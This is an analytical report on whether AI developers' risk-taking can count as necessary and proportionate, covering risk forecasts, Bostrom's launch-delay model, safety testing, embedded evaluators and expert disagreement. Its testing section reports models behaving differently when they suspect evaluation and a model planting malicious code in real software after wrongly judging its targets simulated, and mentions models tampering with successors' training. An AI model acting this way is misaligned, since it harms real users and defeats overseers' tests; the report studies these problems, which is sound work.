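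Some employees of AI developers have given more specific estimates. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). His estimate covered the next decade, and he thought the risk from present models was low, according to Common Dreams. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

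Estimates from outside the companies vary even more. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, says any figure is a wild guess but doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, recently said 10% to 20%, and added that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

These statements cover different outcomes. Amodei's could include disasters that most people would survive, while Hubinger's means the death of everyone. The statements are weak evidence about the true risk but better evidence of what developers believe. A company whose leaders privately expected a 10% risk could not defend its programme, even on a belief-relative standard, by citing a sceptic's estimate of 0.12%. It would have to believe that its AI averts at least 10 percentage points of other risk,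 and none of the estimates above covers averted risk.

### The dangers that AI might reduce

Estimates of other dangers vary greatly with the size of the disaster. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated a 22% chance that, within ten years, a natural pandemic would kill over a million people in a year. Its members' estimates ranged from 10% to 30%. As a check, they counted four such pandemics in the past hundred years, which would suggest a ten-year chance of about 33.5%.

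In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from all natural disasters together.

Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated such risks from June to October. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the two groups as having different claims to knowledge about the future, the experts because they knew the subjects and the superforecasters because they had good forecasting records. A summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar covers their forecasts for AI. The table gives the median forecast of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from three causes.

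| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts on that cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The same superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity at 4% for nuclear war and about 2% for AI, but they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. A developer can make its AI look necessary by comparing the chance that AI causes extinction with the chance that something else kills a million people. The comparison is fair only if both figures use the same death threshold.

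In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a check on the tournament's short-term accuracy. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the more accurate forecasters did not differ noticeably from the others on long-term risk. Their record therefore gives little reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%.

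In another of the institute's studies, on biological risks from language models, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, but only to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA were screened. On these estimates, most of the added risk would be unnecessary, because the same AI could be provided in a less harmful way.

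Bostrom expects superintelligence to help people avoid war and counter new bioweapons, but does not estimate how much it would reduce these risks. He also thinks that AI just short of superintelligence is more likely to raise death rates than to lower them quickly, for instance by spreading the means to make bioweapons. If he is right, a developer might credit its next system with averting some dangers that its earlier systems had helped to create.

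### Why necessity needs differences

A single estimate of AI risk, such as 5%, cannot show whether a programme is necessary. The risk might be 5% at any pace of development, or it might be 9% at a fast pace and 1% at a slow one, with both paces equally likely. The necessity test depends on how much the risk changes with the pace.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey comes closest to measuring such a difference. Experts estimated the risk of a catastrophe from AI and the risk of one of the same size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median estimate for any cause was 15% for 2100. The institute also calculated the share of this total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. If the 2% risk from AI in the slow scenario is about 30% of the total, the total is roughly 6.7%.

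| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | From other causes | From any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2% | about 4.7% | about 6.7% |
| Rapid | 10% | about 5% | 15% |

If the estimates are taken at face value, rapid progress adds 8 percentage points of AI risk and averts no other risk. It therefore fails the necessity test by a wide margin when compared with slow progress.

The calculation is rough. The difference between two medians may not match any expert's view. Some experts thought that AI would play a part in almost every future catastrophe, so they may have blamed AI for pandemics or wars that would have happened without it. The scenarios also describe the pace of progress worldwide, which no single developer controls.

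A larger gap is that the survey gives no estimate of how dangerous the world would be if nobody built more advanced AI, since even its slow scenario includes continued AI progress. Without that estimate, a developer cannot show that its programme is proportionate.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of national security experts in which a majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. Such leadership might protect a country from its rivals, but that is not the same as protection from pandemics or nuclear war, so the result does not settle whether the risk is necessary for those purposes.

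### Counting deaths from ageing and disease

Bostrom reaches very different conclusions about acceptable risk by counting ordinary deaths as well as catastrophes. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that superintelligence might cure. His comparison between launching at once and never launching, described earlier, favours launching at any AI risk below about 97%. If survivors gained only 20 years on top of the 40 they already expect, the limit would be 33%.

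His second model, which adds the option of waiting, has four parts:

- Before the launch, people die at a constant yearly rate *m*₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%.
- After a successful launch, the rate falls to *m*₁, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls as safety research advances. After *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* measures the speed of that research.
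- The best launch date is the one that gives people now alive the most expected years of life.

Setting the cost of further ordinary deaths equal to the gain in safety gives the best delay:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, it is best to launch immediately. The table applies this formula to two speeds of safety research.

| AI risk today | Best delay if research removes 10% of the remaining risk a year | Best delay if it removes 50% a year |
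|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The formula also implies a level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile, (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), which does not depend on the initial risk. This threshold is 18.6% at the slower speed of safety research and 3.4% at the faster speed. At the slower speed, a developer following the model would therefore stop waiting while there was still nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

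Bostrom finds that giving less weight to distant years usually lengthens the best delay, as does assuming that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. Giving priority to people who are badly off shortens it, because the old and the sick have less time to wait.

The most important change for developers is that in Bostrom's later models, the best choice is often to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. This is because he expects safety research to speed up greatly once researchers can study the finished system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer could cite these models to defend fast development, but in many of the scenarios they would also show that deploying the system immediately was unnecessary. Bostrom notes that a leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions,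 though he thinks present leads last only a few months.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That description fits Bostrom's advice about developing AI better than his advice about deploying it. But there are several reasons to doubt that his model could justify a developer's programme.

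Bostrom's analysis concerns only people alive now. In a preface, he says that he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk, and that an overall verdict would need to consider other factors too. If his formula is changed so that the only harm from waiting is a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction from other causes, which a successful launch removes, the level of AI risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile falls from 18.6% to about 0.9% at the slower speed of research. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs AI risk against background dangers in a similar way. It finds that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but stresses that any such figure is very speculative.

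The model also adds up years of life without regard to who gets them. In a footnote, Bostrom allows that AI risk could mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would still raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56, because the remaining 4% would live so long. Under Lazar's test, this could not count as a simple gain, because the developer would be saving some people from natural death by killing others who had done nothing to lose their rights.

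Most forecasters expect smaller medical benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026 in which the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. In Bostrom's first model, adding ten years to the 40 that people already expect to have left would justify an AI risk of at most 20%.

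Even so, the benefits could be large compared with the risk. The same experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress, a difference of 1.15 million lives a year. If the world has 8 billion people and a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of them, the 8 extra percentage points of AI risk in the institute's earlier survey amount to at least 64 million expected deaths. Rapid progress against the three diseases would take about 56 years to save 64 million people. Saving people from other diseases would shorten that time, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would lengthen it tenfold. A developer and its critics could agree on all of these forecasts and still disagree about whether preventing ordinary deaths counts in the programme's favour, and so about the programme itself.

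### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed stating the acceptable level of AI risk as a single number, which he calls a person's "Faust parameter". His own is 2%, so he thinks a smaller chance of AI causing extinction is not a good enough reason to halt its development. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reports his argument that many other things threaten to destroy humanity and AI might save us from them.

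This is a judgement of proportionality because it compares AI development with stopping, and it depends on how large the other threats are. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, including 0.38% from AI. That leaves roughly 0.6% for everything else, so an AI that added a 2% extinction risk could not offset it even by removing every other threat. The median expert put the total at 6% and the AI share at 3%. That leaves 3% for other causes, so AI would offset a 2% risk if it removed about two thirds of them.

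Häggström warns against applying the parameter to each new model. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, the same reasoning seems to allow another 2% for GPT-6, for GPT-7 and for every release by other developers. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. Keeping the total risk of 35 releases at 2% would require an average risk below 0.06% per release. Häggström estimates the present risk at well into double-digit percentages and thinks developers should have to show that it is small.

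His calculation assumes that the risks are independent, but they might not be. If the danger depends mainly on whether one method of controlling AI works, each safe release is some evidence that the next will be safe, although the method might fail on a more capable model. In addition, Aaronson's parameter applies to AI development as a whole, so the objection counts against applying it anew to each release but not against his original claim.

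To justify a new model by necessity, a developer can count only the additional risk that the model would avert. If an earlier model already gives the world good protection against pandemics, the developer cannot count that protection again. A series of releases could therefore keep adding AI risk while each new model averted less than the last.

### A critic's version of the example

In this report's earlier example, which uses invented figures, the developer assumed a 10% chance of catastrophe if it did nothing. A critic might put that chance much lower and think AI is more dangerous than the developer does.

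| Option | Catastrophe from other causes | Averted risk | AI risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2% | none | none | 2% |
| Fast programme | 1% | 1 point | 10% | 11% |
| Slow programme | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 1% | 2.5% |

Both programmes now fail even the proportionality test. The fast programme adds ten times as much risk as it averts, and the slow one adds twice as much. If each point of risk counts equally, the fast programme was already unnecessary on the developer's figures, so in practice the two sides disagree only about the slow one.

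That disagreement comes from three numbers: the risk from other causes if nobody builds the AI, the share of that risk the slow programme removes, and the AI risk the programme adds. The developer's figures were 10%, 40% and 0.5%, while the critic's are 2%, 25% and 1%. The next table starts with the critic's figures and changes one at a time to the developer's.

| Change to the critic's figures | Risk averted by the slow programme | AI risk added | Result |
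|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 points | 1 point | Fails |
| It adds only 0.5% AI risk | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | Breaks even |
| It removes 40% of other risk | 0.8 points | 1 point | Fails |
| The risk without AI is 10% | 2.5 points | 1 point | Passes |

The risk from other causes affects the verdict most. It is the only one of the three figures that can make the slow programme pass when changed alone, because it limits how much risk any programme can avert. With the critic's other figures, the slow programme passes if this risk is above 4%. The experts' forecasts for 2026 imply a risk of about 5% for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, which would just be enough, but the 2022 forecasts of extinction imply a risk well below 4%.

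Changing the estimate of risk from other causes does not justify the fast programme. With the critic's other figures, that risk would have to exceed 20% for the fast programme to be better than doing nothing, and 36% for it to be better than the slow one. To defend the fast programme against this critic, a developer must instead show that the programme's AI risk is far below 10%, and below 1% if the other figures stay the same.

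## Whose evidence counts, and how much inquiry is owed

Under Lazar's definition, necessity depends on the evidence available to the defender, but *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* leaves open when evidence counts as available. That question rarely matters for someone facing a gun, but an AI developer may have test results that nobody outside the company has seen, and may have chosen not to run other tests.

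### Three bodies of evidence

Suppose the defender with the hidden button under his desk had received a letter about it a week earlier and never opened it. He would have had the information without knowing it. Lazar says nobody could expect the original defender to know about the button, which suggests that Lazar would judge this defender more strictly.

For a developer, "available evidence" could mean any of the following:

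- the evidence it holds, including unpublished test results
- the evidence it would hold after diligent inquiry
- the evidence that the public has.

Different bodies of evidence can give different verdicts on whether the hypothetical fast programme is necessary. It averts 2 percentage points more risk than the slow programme, which carries an AI risk of 0.5%, so it is necessary only if its own AI risk is below 2.5%. The developer's unpublished tests might be reassuring even though another month of testing would reveal a serious fault.

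| Evidence | AI risk of the fast programme | Extra AI risk compared with the slow one | Verdict on the fast programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer holds | 2% | 1.5 points | Necessary |
| What it would hold after another month of testing | 5% | 4.5 points | Unnecessary |
| What the public has | 3% | 2.5 points | Unnecessary |

Public evidence is the easiest for outsiders to check, but it cannot settle what the developer may do. If the unpublished tests had been alarming and the published ones reassuring, a public standard would have justified a programme that the developer had good reason to think unnecessary. The developer also chooses much of what the public sees, and may have good reasons for withholding some information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially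 sensitive.

Judging the developer only by the evidence it holds rewards it for not looking for more. But judging it by the evidence it would have after diligent inquiry creates a rule as hard to follow as one that depends on unknown facts, because nobody knows what a test will show before running it.

The developer can, however, use its existing evidence to judge whether testing first would be better than launching without the test. Testing first then becomes another option in Lazar's comparison. If it would give nearly as much protection at much less risk, launching without the test is unnecessary, whatever the test would have shown.

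### When there is no time to look

In her argument from urgency, Frowe calls a demand for strong evidence "simply incompatible with the necessity condition", presumably because a defender who stops to investigate may lose the chance to defend himself. Steinhoff replies that in her main example, where the apparent attacker is an actor with a replica gun, defensive force is not necessary at all. Frowe could answer that the defender must still decide before he can know that. Steinhoff's stronger reply is that a hasty mistake may kill an innocent person.

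Steinhoff also denies that urgency always increases uncertainty. Someone at a crossroads may be unsure which grandmother to visit, but if she hears a child drowning nearby, she knows at once what to do. He accepts that people in a hurry often make more mistakes, but he does not think this justifies replacing a demanding rule with an easy one such as "Do what you think is best", which gives no guidance.

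Frowe's argument depends on how long an inquiry would take and how soon the harm would come. Suppose a developer's programme would avert 6 points of risk spread evenly over a century. Each year of delay would lose about 0.06 points of protection. If the same risk were spread over only the next ten years, a year's delay would lose 0.6 points and a month's delay 0.05. Urgency could then be a reason not to spend ten years on tests, but it would hardly justify skipping a month of testing.

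The harm from delay could be greater if we count deaths from ageing and disease, as Bostrom does, or if a rival would launch something more dangerous in the meantime. But a developer that leaves its safety tests until the last fortnight before a launch has created its own emergency, so it can draw little support from Frowe's argument.

### Culpable ignorance

Holly Smith discusses people who are responsible for their own lack of evidence in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In her example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages the baby's eyes. He does not know that high concentrations are dangerous, but would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith calls his failure to read it a "benighting act" and the harmful treatment an "unwitting wrongful act".

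She asks whether he is to blame only for the benighting act of not reading the journal, or also for the injury. If he is to blame only for not reading it, he is no more blameworthy than a colleague who also neglected it but happened to have no premature babies to treat. If he is to blame for the injury too, his blame depends partly on luck, although he knew no more than his colleague.

A developer that skips a safety test also commits a benighting act. If it later has to decide at once, the launch may be necessary on the evidence it then has, but the developer is still responsible for having so little. If there is still time to run the test, the developer is also making a mistake now by not running it, and is more like a doctor who sets the oxygen with the unread journal open in front of him.

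In *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007), Alexander Guerrero argues that a person can be blameless for not knowing something and still be to blame for what she does while aware that she doesn't know it. His principle is that someone who knows that she doesn't know whether a creature has significant moral status is to blame for killing it, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to.

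A developer is uncertain about probabilities, not about whether people matter, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. Developers who call any estimate of AI risk a guess admit that they do not know the risk. They would have to rely on Guerrero's exception and argue that other dangers compel them to act, which is hard to argue while they could still easily reduce their ignorance.

Guerrero also holds that how thoroughly someone must investigate depends on what she will use her belief to justify. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) similarly proposes that researchers should have stronger evidence for a safety claim the more severe and irreversible the possible failure is. He cites commercial aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours but does not propose that figure for AI, where nobody has the accident records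 needed to calculate such a rate. His rule on its own would not tell a developer when to stop testing, because a catastrophe from other causes could be just as irreversible.

### The shootings in Gibraltar

The European Court of Human Rights separated a mistaken act from the preparations that led to it in *McCann and Others v United Kingdom* (1995). In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Provisional IRA. The soldiers had been briefed that the three had a car bomb, could detonate it by pressing a button, and would probably do so if challenged. In fact all three were unarmed and had no detonator, and the car they had parked in Gibraltar contained no bomb. Police later found their explosives in another car in Spain.

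The European Convention on Human Rights permits lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary". The Court held that force based on an honest belief can meet this standard if there are good reasons for the belief at the time, even if it turns out to be false. It accepted that the soldiers had such a belief, so it found that their actions did not in themselves breach the right to life.

However, the Court held by ten votes to nine that the planning and control of the operation violated the right to life. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border, and had made too little allowance for errors in their intelligence. They expected the attack two days later, so the suspects might have come only to reconnoitre, but they presented working hypotheses to the soldiers as certainties. In the Court's view, this made lethal force almost unavoidable.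 The nine dissenting judges warned against hindsight and thought it had been reasonable to let the suspects in, because an arrest at the border might not have produced enough evidence to hold them.

The judgment concerns a state's duties and does not bind AI developers, but doubts within a company can fail to reach its decision-makers in the same way. Suppose testers report that a system passed every test, though they suspect it behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. If the executives who approve the launch are told only that it passed, they may reasonably believe the system is safe even though the company as a whole has been careless. It would be wrong to judge the company only by what those executives knew.

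### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the 1940s, physicists working on nuclear weapons considered whether an explosion might destroy all life on Earth. They feared that it could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the energy released would spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller studied the danger in a report dated August 1946.

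They compared the energy that fusion would produce in hot air with the energy that the air's electrons would radiate away. Where they lacked data, they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided with enough energy. Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at temperatures far above what existing bombs could produce in a large enough volume of air. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they could not rule out some more complicated form of burning, and they called further work "highly desirable".

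The Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, took place in July 1945, more than a year before this report. Häggström mistakenly treats the report as if it came before the test, and says the project went ahead although the report was inconclusive. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an unpublished study in 1943, and the physicists probably used reasoning similar to the report's before the test, but the 1946 report does not show exactly what evidence they had in 1945.

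That evidence matters because the facts alone would make any inquiry seem pointless. Calculations published in 1979 showed that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances, so Trinity never carried this risk. The physicists could not have known that without some calculations, and the public could not judge the risk because the project was secret.

Häggström sees a parallel with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged the model "probably" not yet able to replicate autonomously but called for more research. Both OpenAI and the physicists admitted uncertainty, but the physicists were in a stronger position. They were studying one known mechanism involving well-understood forces, so they could exaggerate every doubtful quantity and still find that the reaction would die out. No comparable theory sets an upper limit on what an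 advanced AI system might do, so developers have to rely much more on testing the systems.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.8 probability that its planned system carries an AI risk of 1%, and a 0.2 probability that the risk is 20%. Building the system would avert 6 percentage points of other risk. A perfectly reliable test would reveal which figure is right, but its delay and expense would be equivalent to adding 0.2 points of risk. The table shows the net reduction in risk from each option, in points.

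| Option | If AI risk is 1% | If AI risk is 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 5 | −14 | 1.2 |
| Test first, and build only if AI risk is 1% | 4.8 | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building now is proportionate because it is better on average than never building, but it is unnecessary because testing first is better still. In Lazar's terms, building now adds 4 points more AI risk than testing first and averts only 1.4 points more of other risk. The developer can work this out before it knows the test result.

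The test would be worth running if the delay it caused added less than 2.8 points of risk. A delay of just over three years would add 0.2 points if the averted risk is spread evenly over a century. If that risk all falls within ten years, a delay of four months would add the same amount.

Real tests miss some dangerous systems. The next table keeps the other figures and assumes that safe systems always pass.

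| Share of dangerous systems that pass | Average gain from testing first | AI risk of a system that has passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 1% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 3.1% |
| 90% | 1.3 | 4.5% |
| All | 1.0 | 4.8% |

Even a poor test is worth running here, since testing first is better than building now unless about 93% of dangerous systems pass. But passing a poor test is weak evidence of safety. If half of all dangerous systems pass, a developer that takes a pass as proof that the risk is 1% understates the risk by a factor of three.

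The quality of the test matters more if the outlook is worse to begin with. If the probability that the risk is 20% were 0.3 instead of 0.2, building without a test would do more harm than good on average. A pass could then justify building only if the test caught more than one in six dangerous systems.

### How far tests can be trusted in 2026

Nobody knows what share of dangerous AI systems would pass today's tests, partly because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, examines models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its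 developer intends) in 96% of cases.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would elsewhere. Anthropic used a narrower measure and found signs inside the model that suspicion of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) says in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse. Without that information, a developer cannot tell which row of the table above applies to it.

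A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well, which would make it look safer than it is, or it might behave badly because it thinks nobody real will suffer. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that real people outside the test relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer who followed this advice could not dismiss a failed test simply because the model thought it was being tested.

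Häggström considers current tests circular because their results can be trusted only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive its testers, which is part of what the tests are supposed to establish. He adds that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that users keep discovering new abilities in models months after release. He concludes that the procedure is, strictly speaking, useless. That goes too far, because a test that catches only some dangerous systems can still be worth running. But his argument gives a reason to fear that the models most capable of deception are the most likely to pass.

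Outside checks on safety research also seem rare. Navaie examined ten papers on alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or adversarial test of its main claim. He coded this pilot sample alone, and the result is statistically consistent with up to about 28% of such papers citing an outside check. Nine of the ten did discuss their remaining risks or uncertainties.

Testing may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then, the company may have been using it internally for a long time, and a dangerous model could already have done harm, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The invented calculation leaves out this risk because it assumes that testing is harmless. If half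 of the AI risk arose before anyone could run the test, the average gain from testing first would fall from 3.8 points to 1.8. That is still more than the 1.2 points from going ahead without a test, but a developer might do better to start testing earlier.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments.

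The public's evidence may improve less than the evaluators'. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which reviewed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the exceptions it notes.

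Anthropic said its later redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. If so, publishing the evidence might have added to AI risk, and it would be unreasonable to demand full publication. Seeing all the evidence might not have settled the matter either, since METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI announced a similar scheme in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Some of their work adds to the company's own inquiry as well as checking it. METR, for example, is to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest run of one kind of training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's alignment tests capture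 behaviour such as deception.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and that they may publicly explain the limits of their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, some of which are considerable limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

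Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise. Four months or six weeks may also be too short to examine everything relevant to a company's most advanced systems. An assessor that finds no problem in one training run has not shown that the others are safe, and outsiders cannot assume that the company's staff know no more than the assessor.

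## Acting on one's own estimate when others disagree

Suppose a developer has run every test worth running and shown the results to outside assessors, but some assessors still reject its estimate of AI risk. On Lazar's definition, a harm is necessary only if a reasonable agent with the developer's evidence would judge it necessary. The assessors' opinions are part of that evidence, just as a second doctor's diagnosis is evidence about an illness. Philosophers disagree about how much someone who has already reached a conclusion should revise it in response to such opinions.

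### Disagreement between equals

Two people are epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. They have been right equally often in the past. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and take the other's answer about as seriously as her own. Adam Elga defends a general version of this "equal weight" view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He thinks people may favour their own answer only if they have a reason that doesn't depend on the reasoning in dispute.

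Thomas Kelly thinks this view gives too much weight to opinions and too little to the evidence. If one friend did the sum correctly and the other made a mistake, the first has better grounds for her answer, even though both feel equally sure. Kelly later accepted that a peer's opinion also counts for something, so the friend who was right may have to become a little less confident. His view lets a developer keep its estimate if it has judged the evidence well. But the view is hard to apply, because a developer that has judged the evidence badly will usually think it has judged it well.

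The choice between these views can decide whether a programme is necessary. In the invented example, the fast programme is necessary only if its AI risk is below 2.5%. Suppose the developer estimates the risk at 1% and an equally competent assessor estimates it at 3%. Averaging the two gives 2%, which is still below the limit. If the assessor's estimate is 5% instead, the average is 3%, and the programme is not necessary on that figure.

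Disputes about AI involve more questions at once than a dispute about a restaurant bill. Elga accepts that in some moral and political controversies, people disagree about so many related questions that neither side has independent grounds for treating the other as a peer. A developer could say the same of critics who disagree with it about how fast AI will improve, how hard it will be to control and how governments will respond. But any group whose members agree about enough things could dismiss outsiders in this way. A developer would have a better reason to dismiss its critics if it had a record of accurate forecasts.

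### Whether the evidence allows more than one answer

Some philosophers hold that a body of evidence supports only one attitude to any claim, a thesis called uniqueness. Permissivists think the evidence sometimes supports several. Roger White argues for uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). He says that if a juror knew the evidence allowed her to believe either that the defendant was guilty or that he was innocent, she might as well take a pill that gave her one of the two beliefs at random. That doesn't seem a sensible way to find the truth. Miriam Schoenfield replies in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that people can reasonably weigh evidence by different standards. Someone who trusts her own standards has a reason to hold the belief they support, so holding it isn't arbitrary for her.

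If permissivists are right, Lazar's definition may give no single verdict, because reasonable agents with the same evidence could disagree about whether the fast programme is necessary. One could complete the definition by requiring only that *some* reasonable agent would judge the programme necessary, but then a developer could rely on an estimate that it privately rejected. One could instead require that *every* reasonable agent would agree, or use the developer's own estimate if it is reasonable. The last version brings the evidence-relative standard closer to the belief-relative one, though it still excludes beliefs that the evidence cannot support.

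Alternatively, the evidence may support only a range, such as an AI risk between 1% and 10%. This is compatible with uniqueness, because everyone with that evidence should adopt the same range. But the range includes the 2.5% limit, so it doesn't show whether the programme is necessary.

Uniqueness would not solve the practical problem either. Even if the evidence supports exactly one estimate of AI risk, a developer and its critics can still disagree about which one.

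### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In the project with 22 forecasters mentioned earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion could narrow such a disagreement. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 who were worried about it spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, and arguing online and in video calls. The institute asked them to look for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would do most to change their minds. Most of the answers were due by 2030.

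| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
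| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The forecasts are medians. The concerned group's median fell by a fifth, but many participants did not attribute the changes in their forecasts to anything they had heard in the project.

Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The disagreement was also not mostly about the next few years. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

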